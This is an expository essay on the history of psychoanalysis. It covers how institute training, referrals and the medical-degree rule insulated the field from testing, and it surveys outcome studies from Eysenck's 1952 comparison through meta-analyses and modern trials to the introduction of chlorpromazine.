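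Freud was not prepared to give up the claim that repressed conflicts from childhood cause neurosis. Particular versions of it failed, including the one he abandoned in 1897. The general version could in principle be tested by comparing people who have such conflicts with people who do not. But the only accepted way to find out whether someone had a repressed conflict was to analyse them, and few people would agree to several years of analysis just to be in a control group.

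## How training, money and choice of patients protected it

The people who trained analysts, promoted them and paid their fees seldom asked what evidence could count against psychoanalysis, though philosophers did. A young psychiatrist could qualify as an analyst, fill his week with patients and go on to run a university department without having to show that the treatment worked.

### From residency to certification

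Take a doctor who starts a psychiatric residency in about 1960. His teachers at the hospital are analysts or admire them, and they train him to ask what lies behind a symptom. The more ambitious residents are applying to psychoanalytic institutes, so he applies too.

Members of the institute interviewed each applicant and decided whether he was suitable. Most rejections were on psychological grounds. These could include real unfitness, such as a habit of exploiting people, but an interviewer could also treat open scepticism about Freud as a symptom. How often that happened is unknown. Institutes still select partly on personality. The *Admission Policies & Procedures for the Psychoanalytic Training Programs* of SPSI, a current institute, ties suitability to "character traits and ethical values".

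Candidates accepted by a psychoanalytic institute undergo a personal analysis, attend seminars, and treat patients under supervision. According to the encyclopedia article *New York Psychoanalytic Institute*, the New York analysts already had this scheme in the early 1920s. Candidates must undergo the personal analysis, called the training analysis, with a training analyst, a senior member whom the institute has authorised to conduct it.

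When a candidate in training analysis doubted part of the theory, such as the idea that every small boy is his father's rival, his analyst could treat the doubt as resistance, as he would with any patient. An ordinary patient who disagreed could leave, but a candidate who left gave up his career as an analyst. At institutes that let training analysts take an active part in faculty discussions of their own candidates, what a candidate said in treatment could also reach the people who decided whether he advanced. *The History of the William Alanson White* (2021), an account of a dissident New York institute, notes that White was among the first to end this practice. Its training analysts could listen to the supervisors' reports but could add nothing from the candidate's treatment.

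Next the candidate treats patients and describes the sessions to a supervisor. If a patient rejects an interpretation and the candidate thinks the patient may be right, the supervisor can attribute this doubt to a blind spot in the candidate and advise more analysis. Finally the institute certifies him. Analysts who passed the same steps judge him at each one.

Analysts still depended on their senior colleagues after certification. Kirsner writes that most had no salary and lived on private practice, with patients whom senior colleagues referred to them. Members were therefore reluctant to say anything in a debate that might lose them a referral. An influential training analyst could also steer a favourite safely through the whole of training, which the analyst Phyllis Greenacre called the "convoy" phenomenon. Another analyst, Jacob Arlow, wrote in 1972 that in many places a person's career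 might depend on who his training analyst had been.

Psychoanalytic training could remove most sceptics even if nobody set out to exclude them. In an invented example, a hundred residents, half of them believers and half doubters, go through the four steps of admission, training analysis, supervision and certification. At each step, 90 per cent of the remaining believers and 60 per cent of the remaining doubters pass. About 33 believers and 6 doubters finish, so the doubters fall from half the group to about one in six, although most of those who reached each step passed it. The example leaves out doubters who never applied and those who changed their minds during training.

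### The case for the training analysis

Analysts had a serious reason for requiring candidates to undergo analysis, and one can find it sensible without believing in the Oedipus complex. Freud had argued that a doctor who represses something in himself will fail to see it in his patients. A candidate who is afraid of his own anger, for example, might steer every patient away from theirs. By being analyzed, he would also learn what transference feels like to a patient and how much he was going to ask of people.

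But these reasons justify a personal analysis without justifying giving the analyst a say in the candidate's future. That arrangement probably made the analysis worse, since a candidate who thinks his analyst may report on him has a motive to hide what the treatment is meant to uncover. Kirsner would abolish the position of training analyst. Candidates would choose their own analyst, who would take no part in assessing them, and the institute would judge them on their seminar papers and supervised cases.

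The best evidence that training analyses passed on beliefs comes from London. Arlow reported that Anna Freud, Freud's daughter, described the training there to the New York faculty. London had two schools, the Freudians and the followers of Melanie Klein, who placed the decisive conflicts much earlier in infancy. All candidates took the same first course. After perhaps two years of analysis they could continue with either school, and without fail they chose their own analyst's. Anna Freud thought they did so mostly because they identified with the analyst, and less because of insight.

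She was involved in the quarrel with Klein, and her account was published second-hand. Some candidates may also have started with an analyst whose views they already liked. Still, if candidates had been weighing two theories against the same evidence, at least a few should have switched sides. Kirsner adds that postwar Germany had no Kleinians because it had no Kleinian training analysts.

### Critics and dissenters inside the institutes

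Analysts complained about this too, including some very senior ones. Robert Knight, as president of APsaA, told its members in 1953 that words such as "orthodox" and "deviant" belonged to religions and fanatical political movements. Otto Kernberg, who later became president of the International Psychoanalytic Association, wrote in 1986 that analysts too often taught in "an atmosphere of indoctrination rather than of open scientific exploration". He thought everyone regarded the training analysis as the real education, with supervision second and courses far less important.

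Ten years later, Kernberg (1996) turned to satire in *Thirty Methods To Destroy The Creativity Of Psychoanalytic Candidates*, which listed ways that institutes were already stifling their candidates' creativity. They slowed candidates' progress, taught Freud's key papers repeatedly without questioning them, kept candidates away from the scientific life of the local society and discouraged original work. Senior analysts also did not present their own cases in full. This may have done the most to keep the theory from being corrected, because candidates never saw how often an experienced analyst's interpretations went wrong.

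Kernberg's satirical list contains no counts and describes a later period than the 1950s. Kirsner (1998) gathered more evidence in *Unfree associations*, an inner political history of four institutes, in New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles. Eisold, in *Review of Unfree Associations*, calls the later book version a labour "of love and of rage" and says that it draws on interviews with more than 150 analysts over almost twenty years. Kirsner concluded that institutes certified people as experts in knowledge that the field did not have. Nobody could test a candidate against that knowledge, so his standing came from the person who had analysed him, a process Kirsner calls "anointment".

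Kirsner's interviews are good evidence of how the institutes felt from inside. But many of the people he spoke to had fought in the quarrels they described, and the institutes were slow to release documents he might have used to check their memories. He also had no comparison group. Young lawyers and surgeons depend on their seniors too, and the interviews don't show how much worse the analysts were. Kirsner's explanation of the difference seems plausible. He argues that people in many other fields can settle an argument with public data, while psychoanalysts had little to appeal to except seniority.

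Analysts held different beliefs and quarrelled constantly. Karen Horney, a German-born analyst in New York, published two books in 1937 and 1939 that departed from Freud by giving more weight to culture and present relationships. According to Crowley and Green (1983), the books led the New York institute to restrict her work with students. *The History of the William Alanson White* mentions another possible reason, her sexual relationships with students and younger colleagues, but says nobody can be certain how much these influenced the decision. She resigned in 1941. Four colleagues and many of their students left with her, and they formed their own association.

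Marmor (1973) reprints a letter in which New York dissidents explained why they were leaving. They wrote that they had fought the dogmatism of psychoanalytic education for years without success, and that most members of the society seemed to think political power could settle scientific questions. Clara Thompson, who had left with Horney, became the first director of the White institute. *William Alanson White Institute*, an article in APsaA's own magazine, now praises the institute's founders for resisting the "increasingly entrenched rigidities" of the orthodox.

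In these splits, critics left the older institutes, and the members who stayed were more alike in their views. The disputes rarely concerned the whole theory. Arlow observed that most were over who should have the right to train analysts, and the breakaway groups went on analysing patients and training analysts. A psychiatrist could choose among several kinds of psychoanalysis, but it was hard to raise the question at an institute of whether any of them worked.

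### The rule that analysts must be physicians

In most countries someone without a medical degree could become an analyst, and Freud wanted it that way. When Theodor Reik, an analyst who was not a doctor, faced legal challenges in the 1920s over his right to practise, Freud wrote a short book in his defence, *The Question of Lay Analysis*. He thought an education in psychology prepared people for the work better than medical school did. In private he said that as long as he lived he would resist medicine's attempts to swallow psychoanalysis.

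American analysts largely limited their profession to doctors. In the early 1920s New York admitted only physicians to its courses, to fit in with the recent standardisation of American medical education. In 1938 APsaA restricted membership to doctors with psychiatric training. It granted a few waivers, including one to the child analyst Erik Erikson, but kept the rule until a lawsuit ended it in the 1980s.

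There were reasons to require analysts to be doctors. A doctor is more likely to notice that a patient's headaches come from a tumour, and a medical licence offers patients some protection from quacks. Many American analysts also believed that their strictness made them better than their European colleagues.

Requiring analysts to have a medical degree was certainly good for their standing. An analyst who was also a physician could teach in a medical school, sit on hospital committees and head a department of psychiatry, which few American laymen could have done. The requirement probably raised analysts' incomes as well, because potential competitors had to complete medical school and a residency before starting at an institute. Kirsner writes that in the best years New York graduates could count on full practices.

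Psychologists were the obvious competitors. Scull says that in 1940 there were essentially no clinical psychologists in the United States, but many psychologists treated soldiers during the war and wanted to continue. In 1946 David Rapaport, a psychologist and one of APsaA's exceptions, tried to set up a training programme for them at the Menninger Clinic. He soon came into conflict with the Menninger brothers, who insisted that a medical man must always be "the quarterback" of the team that treated a patient.

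So the psychologists organised their own training. At a meeting in Boulder, Colorado, in 1949, they agreed that students would spend two years studying psychological theory and research methods, including statistics, and then do intensive clinical work before the PhD. The analysts had therefore kept out the only group of therapists routinely trained to test whether a treatment works.

The closed atmosphere of the institutes, including the deference to training analysts, did not depend on the medical rule. Kirsner expected to blame the rule when he began his research, but gave up the idea when he found much the same problems in medical and non-medical institutes, and in London, Paris and Melbourne as well as New York. The rule does explain a good deal about the analysts' prestige and money, and about who was missing from their seminars.

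### Why institutes did little research

University psychologists in the 1950s needed publications and grants to advance, while analysts at institutes needed patients. The New York institute ran its own teaching and funded itself from the start, so no dean or outside funder could ask its members what they had discovered. Members earned their income by analysing people and received no fee for the hours they spent on research.

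Promotion also favored analysts who mainly treated patients. Under the late-1990s rules that Kirsner describes, an analyst could become a training analyst only if he had practiced analysis as his main professional activity for at least five years after graduation. This normally excluded people whose main work was teaching or research. The rules may have been different in 1960, but the analysts with the most authority already spent their days with patients.

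Psychologists received 60 per cent of federal research funds and analysts 5 per cent. Scull explains the gap partly by temperament, saying that analysts were disinclined to run large experiments on treatment. The shares don't prove this, since they don't show how many analysts applied and were rejected, and a good part of the psychologists' money may have paid for work unrelated to therapy. Whatever the reason, few analysts had to satisfy a reviewer who wanted a comparison group. The federal money that had helped them most was for training residents, and it did not depend on results.

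The analysts who headed university departments could have demanded research, but the universities had left the teaching of the full treatment to the institutes. The research would also have been hard to do, since one treatment lasted years, took place in private and had no agreed measure of success. Kernberg still criticises his colleagues for the lack of systematic research in the interview *Otto Kernberg on Psychoanalysis and Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy*, while maintaining that analysis can change people's personalities.

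### Fees and patients

In the first half of the twentieth century, most patients of dynamic psychiatrists paid for their own treatment, so the therapists generally had no third party to answer to, as Mayes and Horwitz point out. Unhappy patients could leave, which was some check on the therapists, but an analyst could attribute a departure to resistance and so learn very little from it. A patient who stayed for four years had spent a great deal of money and had a strong motive to believe it was well spent.

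Analysts also had some choice in whom they treated. Critics came to call the preferred patients "YAVIS", short for young, attractive, verbal, intelligent and successful. The same critics described psychotherapy as the purchase of friendship, and complained that therapists looked after discontented people and neglected those who were really ill. The preference may have been practical rather than cynical, since patients had to be able to talk about themselves for several hours a week, attend regularly and pay.

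But these patients also have a good chance of getting better without help. A man of thirty with a good job, friends and some money comes to an analyst because he is miserable in his marriage. Over the next four years he may well divorce, reconcile with his wife, or become less bothered by the marriage.

An analyst who sees eight patients five times a week fills a forty-hour week. If each treatment lasts four years, he finishes about two a year, or twenty in ten years. If 60 per cent of such patients (an invented figure) would improve over four years with or without treatment, and analysis has no effect, he will on average still see twelve of his twenty patients improve, each after hundreds of hours of work together. Few people in his position would conclude that they had contributed nothing, and he would not see the patients who recovered without analysis, who might have shown him this.

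Nor did analysts pool their cases to any great effect, as APsaA's failed survey of the 1950s had shown.

The most senior analysts, who judged candidates and set the standards, may have had the least reliable evidence, because much of their experience came from the patients least free to contradict them. A training analyst's practice included candidates, who came four or five times a week, and Kirsner notes that this supply was especially valuable when other patients were scarce. Candidates were young, educated and verbal, and the institute had already turned away applicants it considered disturbed. They also needed to qualify, and their analyst might have a say in their careers, so few patients can have had stronger reasons to accept a false interpretation.

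### Eli Robins in St. Louis

A psychiatrist who rejected psychoanalysis could still make a career, but only away from the institutions where it dominated. Eli Robins trained at Harvard in the 1940s under Mandel Cohen, one of the few teachers there who looked for biological causes of mental illness. Like many residents of the time, Robins underwent analysis. He stopped after a year, called it "silly" and never learned to practise it.

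Robins also had personal reasons to distrust psychoanalysis. One of his relatives had killed himself while doctors at McLean Hospital, near Boston, were treating his severe depression with psychoanalytic methods. Doctors had also once told Robins that he had hysteria, a condition in which emotional conflict supposedly produces bodily symptoms, when he actually had polio. Neither these two cases nor an analyst's successes could settle whether the theory was true, and an analyst might have attributed Robins's doubts to resistance. But that made no difference to his career, because he was not a candidate at an institute.

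In 1949 he moved to Washington University in St. Louis, at first as a fellow in the biochemist Oliver Lowry's laboratory. He published on brain chemistry. In 1956 and 1957 he studied suicides in the city by interviewing people who had been in regular contact with the victims before their deaths. He and two colleagues, Samuel Guze and George Winokur, also began to write explicit criteria for psychiatric diagnoses.

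Because he had a laboratory and a university post, he didn't depend on referrals, which discouraged analysts from criticising one another. Other scientists judged his work without regard to who had analysed him. In 1963, when analysts or their sympathisers ran almost every other department, he became head of his. He could then hire psychiatrists who shared his doubts and train residents who didn't want to join a psychoanalytic institute.

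## What studies of treatment results found

Analysts had no comparison group for the patients they saw improve, and in 1952 Hans Eysenck tried to assemble one from other people's published figures. Eysenck, a psychologist at the Maudsley Hospital in London, disagreed with a committee of the American Psychological Association that wanted clinical psychologists to learn psychotherapy. He thought somebody should first check whether it worked.

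### Eysenck's comparison

*The Effects of Psychotherapy* (Eysenck, 1952) drew on nineteen reports covering more than 7,000 neurotic patients. Some had been in psychoanalysis, and the rest had received "eclectic" treatment, in which the therapist mixes methods. Eysenck sorted the patients into four groups: cured or much improved, improved, slightly improved, and a last group of those who had not improved, had died or had left treatment. He counted only the first two groups as successes.

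*Estudios sobre la eficacia terapéutica de los procedimientos psicoanalíticos* (Vallvé Leal, 2013), a doctoral thesis from Barcelona, gives Hans Eysenck's counts for psychoanalysis. They covered 760 patients, 484 from the Berlin institute and most of the others from London, Chicago and the Menninger Clinic. Of the 760, 176 were cured, 159 improved and 161 slightly improved. The remaining 264 did not improve, died or left treatment.

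Eysenck used two older sets of figures for neurotics without psychotherapy. Landis had found that New York's state hospitals discharged 72 per cent of their neurotic patients as recovered or improved, after custodial care and very little psychotherapy. Denker had followed 500 people who claimed disability payments from an insurance company for neurosis. All had been unable to work for at least three months, and their own doctors gave them sedatives, tonics and reassurance. After one year 45 per cent had recovered, and after two years 72 per cent had. Denker's standard was fairly strict, since he counted patients as recovered only if they returned to work, kept working for at least five years and had few complaints left.

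The success rates were 44 per cent for psychoanalysis, 64 per cent for eclectic treatment and 72 per cent for the comparison groups. Eysenck remarked that patients who had more psychotherapy seemed less likely to recover. But he cautioned that the figures did not rule out that therapy could work, and that a definite answer would need a carefully planned experiment. He concluded that about two-thirds of neurotics recover or improve markedly within two years, with or without psychotherapy, and that nobody had shown that therapists did better.

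### Counting the patients who left

The figure of 44 per cent depends partly on how Eysenck counted patients who broke off analysis. He classed them as failures, reasoning that someone who leaves treatment no better is not a success. About a third of the analytic patients had left. Eysenck also reported the success rate among those who finished, which was 66 per cent (335 of roughly 507).

He also counted slight improvement as failure. Counting it as success raises the rate to 65 per cent of everyone who started treatment. Among those who finished, the rate rises to about 98 per cent, because nearly all the patients in the bottom group had left.

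| | Everyone who started | Only those who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Slight improvement counts as failure | 44% | 66% |
| Slight improvement counts as success | 65% | about 98% |

Robert Knight, who later became president of APsaA, had pooled much of the same material in 1941. By Vallvé Leal's account, 292 of Knight's 952 patients left within six months, 90 stayed without success, and 570 recovered or improved, which is 60 per cent of those who started and 86 per cent of those who stayed. Knight included 151 psychotic patients, who did worse than the others and whom Eysenck left out. Knight counted a case as a success if the improvement could be attributed to the analysis, so he assumed that analysis caused improvement, which Eysenck wanted someone to prove.

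A person deciding whether to begin an analysis needs the improvement rate for everyone who started, since he can't know whether he will stay. Although an analyst might fairly say that a patient who leaves after three weeks hasn't had an analysis, the rate among those who finish can look good even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would get better without treatment, and that people who feel no better are more likely to quit. If 45 of the 50 who get better stay, but only 20 of the other 50 do, the analyst sees 45 successes among 65 finishers, or 69 per cent.

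Reports from private practice had the same problem. According to *Practice-Based Evidence*, Heilbrunn published results in 1966 from seventeen years of psychoanalysis and psychoanalytic therapy. Of 173 patients, 77 (45 per cent) improved, but Heilbrunn had excluded more than 80 others who stayed only briefly. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to about 30 per cent.

Eysenck's rule was nevertheless harsher on the analysts than he seems to have noticed. A patient who quit analysis and recovered six months later counted as a failure, while one of Denker's claimants could recover just as slowly and count as a success, because the insurer kept track of him whatever treatment he had. Eysenck was lenient towards the analysts in another respect, because he used Denker's recovery rate after two years, although many analyses lasted longer and the rate after five years was about 90 per cent.

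### Replies to Eysenck

The American psychologist Lester Luborsky replied to Eysenck in a three-page article, *A note of Eysenck's article 'The effects of psychotherapy'* (1954). Saul Rosenzweig also published a reply that year.

The comparison groups were easy to criticize. The most important part of Denker's standard for recovery was a return to work after a breakdown. An analytic patient might never have stopped working and might have sought treatment for loneliness that began in childhood, so returning to work couldn't measure his recovery. Landis had admitted that his hospital patients differed from other neurotics in severity and social class, and Eysenck thought the hospitals' standard of recovery was probably lenient. Eysenck believed the comparison patients were at least as ill as those in therapy, but he had no agreed measure of illness to show it.

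Hans Strupp, another American psychologist, added in 1963 that nobody had said what the "treatment" consisted of. He also complained that Eysenck wrote about neurosis as though people caught it and then got over it. Wampold (2013) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that Eysenck dismissed this reply as "irrelevant, incompetent and immaterial". In Wampold's view, each man was defending his own school, which was behaviour therapy for Eysenck and psychodynamic therapy for Strupp. Behaviour therapists had a rival treatment to offer if psychoanalysis did no good. They try to change a symptom directly, for example by getting a frightened patient used to what he fears.

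Allen Bergin reviewed the studies of untreated neurotics in 1971 and put their recovery rate closer to 30 per cent than to two-thirds. Stanley Rachman, a behaviour therapist, disputed this the same year. Bergin's admirers wrote that he had dismantled the Eysenck "myth", and Eysenck replied that Rachman had refuted Bergin. The dispute could continue because nobody had randomly assigned similar patients to analysis or to no analysis.

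Researchers later compared how fast patients improved, using Eysenck's untreated group. They estimated that after eight weeks, half of the patients in psychotherapy had improved, compared with 2 per cent of the untreated patients. If this is right, therapy at least speeds up recovery. But Denker's first count came after a year, so the eight-week estimate for his patients depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted.

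Critics also doubted Eysenck's figures, and eventually Eysenck himself. Vallvé Leal considers the data unreliable. He points out that the Berlin institute had reported 721 cases, 604 of them completed, while Eysenck used 484, and that Eysenck used only 42 of the 100 patients from the Menninger Clinic. Some of the gap arose because Eysenck left out schizophrenic, manic-depressive and paranoid patients, as he stated.

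A more serious problem emerged in 2019, long after Eysenck's death, when an inquiry at King's College London judged 26 of his articles unsafe. They were mostly about personality as a cause of cancer and heart disease, and he had written them with Ronald Grossarth-Maticek, whose results other scientists found impossible to believe. This is a good reason not to take Eysenck's word for anything. His 1952 article requires less trust than most, however, because he worked from published reports and others could redo his counts.

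### The analysts' own figures

APsaA might have answered Eysenck with figures from its 1950s survey of members, but fewer and fewer of them had returned the forms. *Report of Ad Hoc Committee on Central Fact-Gathering Data* (Hamburg, Bibring and colleagues, 1967) presented the available data nine years after collection stopped. Poor data would explain the delay as well as embarrassment over poor results would.

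Missing forms can make a survey like this almost useless. Suppose analysts begin 1,000 treatments and report the results of 300, in which 270 patients improved. The improvement rate is 90 per cent among the reported cases, but among all 1,000 it could be anything from 27 per cent, if none of the missing patients improved, to 97 per cent, if all of them did. Analysts may also have been more likely to send in the cases they were proud of.

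Complete returns would still have recorded the analysts' opinions of their own work. The American Mental Health Foundation's *Issues in Research in the Psychoanalytic Process, Part 1* cites Shakow's 1960 warning that an analyst takes part in what he observes and can grasp, remember and report only some of it. A 1962 New York Times article on Eysenck's work quoted Lawrence Kubie, a prominent analyst, who regarded the lack of critical and objective evaluation as a sign of where psychiatry was weakest.

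Several institutes later studied their own patients. Henry Bachrach and three colleagues, all sympathetic to psychoanalysis, reviewed this research in 1991. According to Vallvé Leal's summary of their review, the studies that counted results covered 550 patients of analysts in training and 139 patients of qualified analysts. Between 60 and 90 per cent of the patients whom analysts considered suitable had benefited, usually in the opinion of an analyst and without an untreated group for comparison. Knight had reported much the same rates fifty years earlier, and his figures had much the same weakness.

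The review also found that only about half of the patients the institutes had picked as suitable went on to develop what analysts call an analytic process, in which transference and resistance appear and the analyst can work on them. The first interviews did little to predict which patients would do so, or how much anyone would benefit. This is some evidence that analysts weren't very good at choosing patients, though they had put great trust in their ability to do it.

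### The Menninger project

Analysts also carried out one study that could have produced evidence against their theory. In the 1950s, researchers at the Menninger Foundation in Topeka began a thirty-year study of 42 patients, half of them in psychoanalysis and half in other psychotherapy by analytically trained therapists. Nearly twenty authors published about seventy articles and monographs on the project before the final account, *Forty-two Lives in Treatment* (Wallerstein, 1986), appeared.

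The therapists used expressive and supportive techniques. An expressive therapist offers interpretations to help the patient recognise his conflicts. A supportive therapist encourages him, gives advice and helps him manage with the defences he already has. According to analytic theory, only expressive technique should bring about "structural" change, a lasting change in how the person deals with his wishes and fears. Support might make him feel better for a while, but the conflict would remain after the support ended. Before treatment began, the researchers recorded what they expected for each patient.

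The psychoanalyses on the whole achieved less than the researchers had predicted, and the supportive treatments often achieved more. The analysts had also given much more support than they had planned. Gabbard and Westen (2003), in *Rethinking Therapeutic Action*, report Wallerstein's conclusion that supportive methods had produced structural changes as durable as those from interpretation. Wallerstein also told his colleagues that they idealised insight.

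Popper had asked what result analysts would agree in advance to count against their theory, and here some analysts came close to naming one. They believed in psychoanalysis, stated their predictions beforehand, and published a result they had not wanted. The result counts against the claim that a patient needs insight for lasting change, which was a premise of the tally argument. It doesn't bear on Freud's account of how neuroses begin.

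Still, the evidence is not strong. The staff chose the treatment that seemed right for each patient, so the two groups differed from the start. Menninger patients were also often sicker than the usual analytic patient. The project had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either treatment achieved.

Some later researchers thought the overall comparison had hidden a real difference. *Stability of the patient-by-treatment interaction in the Menninger Psychotherapy Research Project* describes Blatt's 1992 finding that the best treatment depended on the type of patient. Psychoanalysis did more for people preoccupied with control and with who they were, while the other therapy did more for people preoccupied with their relationships. Blatt measured this by how much malevolent, destructive imagery patients saw in inkblots. Dividing the 42 patients by both treatment and type left only about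 ten in each group, and seeing less of this imagery does not necessarily mean that a patient's life improved. The idea is plausible, but testing it would require a much larger study.

### Smith, Glass and the tie between therapies

By the mid-1970s, psychologists had carried out hundreds of controlled studies of psychotherapy and still disagreed about what these added up to. In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass published a way of combining them that Glass had devised, called meta-analysis. For each study they calculated an effect size:

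effect size = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) / standard deviation of untreated group

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. Dividing a study's result by it puts a study that used an anxiety questionnaire on the same scale as one that counted panic attacks, which lets researchers average their results. By 1980 Smith and Glass, with Thomas Miller, had done this for 475 controlled evaluations.

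National Elf Service's *Psychotherapy for adult depression* gives the main result of 1977, that the average patient who received therapy was better off than 75 per cent of those in the control groups. This does not mean that therapy helped three patients in four, since the figure would be 50 per cent even if therapy did nothing. With bell-shaped scores, 75 per cent corresponds to an effect size of about 0.67.

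Eysenck rejected the method, but according to Wampold, critics who reanalysed the studies or ran their own meta-analyses came to similar results. Eysenck seems to have been wrong to doubt that talking to a therapist does any good, but the size of the benefit is less certain. In 2018 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reanalysed trials of therapy for depression. When they excluded trials that used waiting lists for comparison and trials with serious flaws, and corrected for unpublished failures, the average effect shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

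Luborsky (1975) gathered trials comparing different forms of therapy and found mostly ties. *Are All Psychotherapies Equivalent* (1986) summarized a decade of reviews and similarly concluded that psychotherapy works, but that no one had shown any school's therapy to work substantially better than the others.

However, finding no difference in a small trial is weak evidence that two therapies work equally well. If one therapy helps 60 per cent of patients and another helps 50 per cent, a trial with thirty patients in each group has only about a one in eight chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Meta-analysts reduce this problem by pooling many trials, and Wampold reports that they still found no consistent differences, either in general or for specific disorders. Large differences between the main therapies are therefore unlikely, but there could still be modest ones for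 particular kinds of patient.

Psychoanalysis proper was hardly tested. Vallvé Leal searched for studies of it up to the end of 2010 and found 104, more than half of them reports of single cases. Only four were clinical trials, and the earliest experiment he lists dates from 1986. So while psychoanalysis led American psychiatry, and while it was losing that lead, nobody had run a trial that could have shown whether four years of it did more than a few months of ordinary therapy. Analysts could truthfully say that no such trial had gone against them, but they were asking patients for far more time and money than other therapists did, and insurers would soon want to know what benefit the extra treatment brought.

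### The evidence today

Researchers have now tested psychodynamic therapy in a respectable number of trials, mostly of short treatments. Andrew Gerber and colleagues counted 94 randomised trials published between 1974 and May 2010, and the therapy lasted less than a year in 72 of them. Vallvé Leal reproduces their results.

| Compared with | Psychodynamic therapy better | No difference | Psychodynamic therapy worse |
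|---|---|---|---|
| An inactive control, such as a waiting list | 27 | 12 | 1 |
| Another active treatment | 6 | 47 | 10 |

Shedler (2010), in *Efficacy of Psychodynamic Psychotherapy*, argued more enthusiastically that the benefits of psychodynamic therapy are as large as those of therapies promoted as "evidence based", and that patients seem to keep improving after treatment ends. He also suggested that other therapies may succeed partly because their better practitioners use psychodynamic techniques. He may be right, but a behaviour therapist could equally say that good analysts succeed by using behavioural techniques, and equal results can't show which of them is right.

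In 2023 Falk Leichsenring and colleagues published an umbrella review, a review of recent meta-analyses, in *World Psychiatry*. They found that psychodynamic therapy worked better than control conditions for depression, anxiety disorders, personality disorders and distressing bodily symptoms, and about as well as other therapies. They rated the evidence as high in quality for depression and bodily symptoms and moderate for the rest, and strongly recommended the treatment. Their findings call for some caution because several of the reviewers have spent their careers on psychodynamic therapy, and because the flaws that Cuijpers and colleagues found in depression trials are common to research on every school of therapy. Even so, it would now be very hard to defend the claim that psychodynamic therapy does nothing.

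Support for longer treatment is weaker. Only twelve of Gerber's trials tested psychodynamic therapy that lasted more than a year. Vallvé Leal counts sixteen comparisons in these trials, ten of which favoured the long therapy. But in eight comparisons, the other patients received usual care, relaxation or something similar, which he finds hard to tell apart from a placebo. Results were mixed when the long therapy was compared with more serious treatments. A Finnish trial with 198 patients found no difference between long psychodynamic therapy, short psychodynamic therapy and a brief treatment focused on solving problems. In a trial for borderline personality disorder, a condition of unstable moods and relationships, an analytic therapy focused on transference did worse than the treatment it was compared with.

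Even these long treatments usually involved one or two sessions a week, rather than the four or five of a full analysis. Vallvé Leal could recommend psychoanalysis itself only for certain disorders and with considerable limitations. One of the four trials suggested a benefit in patients with unstable diabetes, but the outcome it measured was blood sugar. Another found no difference between psychoanalysis, psychodynamic therapy and behaviour therapy.

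### Does a treatment that works show that its theory is true?

Grünbaum had argued that a cure does not prove the analyst's interpretations if rival treatments can also cure people. The similar results of different therapies support his argument, since behaviour therapists' patients recover without learning anything about their childhood wishes. Analysts' patients also recover without practising anything they are afraid of, so it seems more likely that much of the benefit comes from what the therapies share, such as the attentive listener and the hope that Freud's critics had pointed to, than that each therapy works for its own reasons and happens to be equally effective.

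Researchers can test this more directly by changing only one ingredient of the treatment. In a trial published in 2006, Per Høglend and colleagues gave a hundred patients a year of psychodynamic therapy. Only half of the patients heard interpretations of the transference, but overall the two groups did equally well. A trial of this size could have missed a modest effect, but analysts had regarded this kind of interpretation as the centre of the treatment, so one would have expected patients to do noticeably worse without it.

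Patients' recoveries don't prove the theories that replaced Freud's in therapy either. From 1979 on, researchers wrote manuals specifying exactly what therapists should do, starting with Aaron Beck's cognitive-behaviour treatment for depression. Wampold reports that therapists who follow their manual more closely don't get better results. He also quotes Alan Kazdin, a leading researcher on therapy, who wrote in 2009 that we do not know why therapy leads to change.

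A failed treatment would not have refuted Freud's account of where neuroses come from, either. A surgeon may know exactly how a patient's spinal cord was severed and still be unable to repair it. Even a well-run trial of treatment can't replace the comparison of neurotic and healthy people that Grünbaum had asked for.

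## Drugs, families and the treatment of severe mental illness

Psychoanalysis for neurosis went largely untested, but researchers ran trials of psychodynamic therapy for schizophrenia because American hospitals had a drug to compare it with from 1954. People with schizophrenia may hear voices, believe that others are plotting against them, or think in ways nobody else can follow. Freud considered them unsuitable for psychoanalysis, but a line of American analysts disagreed. *Psychodynamic treatment of schizophrenia* (Mueser and Berenbaum, 1990) describes these analysts' approach as the dominant model of treatment for decades, although most patients in state hospitals never received it.

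### What chlorpromazine did and did not do

The discovery of chlorpromazine owed nothing to any theory of mental illness. Chemists at a French firm had made the drug as an antihistamine. Davis and Cole (1975), in *Antipsychotic Drugs*, recount how a French doctor named Laborit tried it to dampen the body's reaction to surgery and noticed how calm it made people. In 1952 two French psychiatrists, Delay and Deniker, gave it to schizophrenic patients and saw their psychosis recede as well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1954.

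Chlorpromazine reduced hallucinations, suspicion and disordered thinking, mostly within the first six weeks. It calmed agitated patients and also made slow, withdrawn ones more active. Some doctors regarded it as just another sedative, but phenobarbital, an ordinary sedative, makes people at least as sleepy and does nothing for psychosis.

The drugs seldom cured anyone. Davis and Cole were enthusiasts, but they admitted that the drugs did not help a patient find a job, get on with his family or stay motivated enough to keep out of hospital. Many patients also hated the side effects. Some developed the tremor, stiffness and masklike face of Parkinson's disease, and others felt driven to keep moving and could not sit down. A doctor could easily mistake the drugs' effects for the illness, since stiffness and a blank face look rather like the apathy of schizophrenia.

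### Why the analysts kept their position

Analysts still led the profession for about twenty years after chlorpromazine was introduced, partly because the drug was mostly given to patients they did not treat. It was used in the state hospitals, where few psychiatrists worked, and took no business from analysts who saw unhappy professionals in their offices. Drugs for anxiety and depression followed in the same decade, and general practitioners adopted them, but Harrington finds that the intellectual leaders of psychiatry did not see these as a threat either.

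Psychiatrists had also heard such claims before. Robert Felix, NIMH's director, recalled in 1975 that people had hailed shock treatment, insulin and lobotomy in turn as the answer to madness. He had therefore wanted to treat the new drugs more conservatively, but added, "I think I was wrong." His caution was reasonable, because a doctor in 1955 had no good way to tell chlorpromazine from the earlier false hopes.

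Psychoanalytic theory could easily accommodate chlorpromazine. According to Scull, analysts at first ignored such drugs or claimed that they only reduced the most obvious symptoms, so that the "real work" of psychotherapy could proceed. In their view, a pill might suppress a symptom without touching the conflict behind it. This position was plausible, because chlorpromazine left many patients with serious problems, and some became calm enough to talk to a therapist for the first time.

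The drug also came without a theory to rival psychoanalysis. In the 1950s, physiologists at the National Heart Institute began to work out how the new drugs altered chemicals such as serotonin in the nervous systems of animals. Julius Axelrod won a Nobel Prize in 1970 for related work on antidepressants. The science was impressive, but a drug's effect on the level of a chemical does not show that the wrong level caused the illness. Harrington writes that few researchers, if any, publicly called for a change of leadership in psychiatry because of this work.

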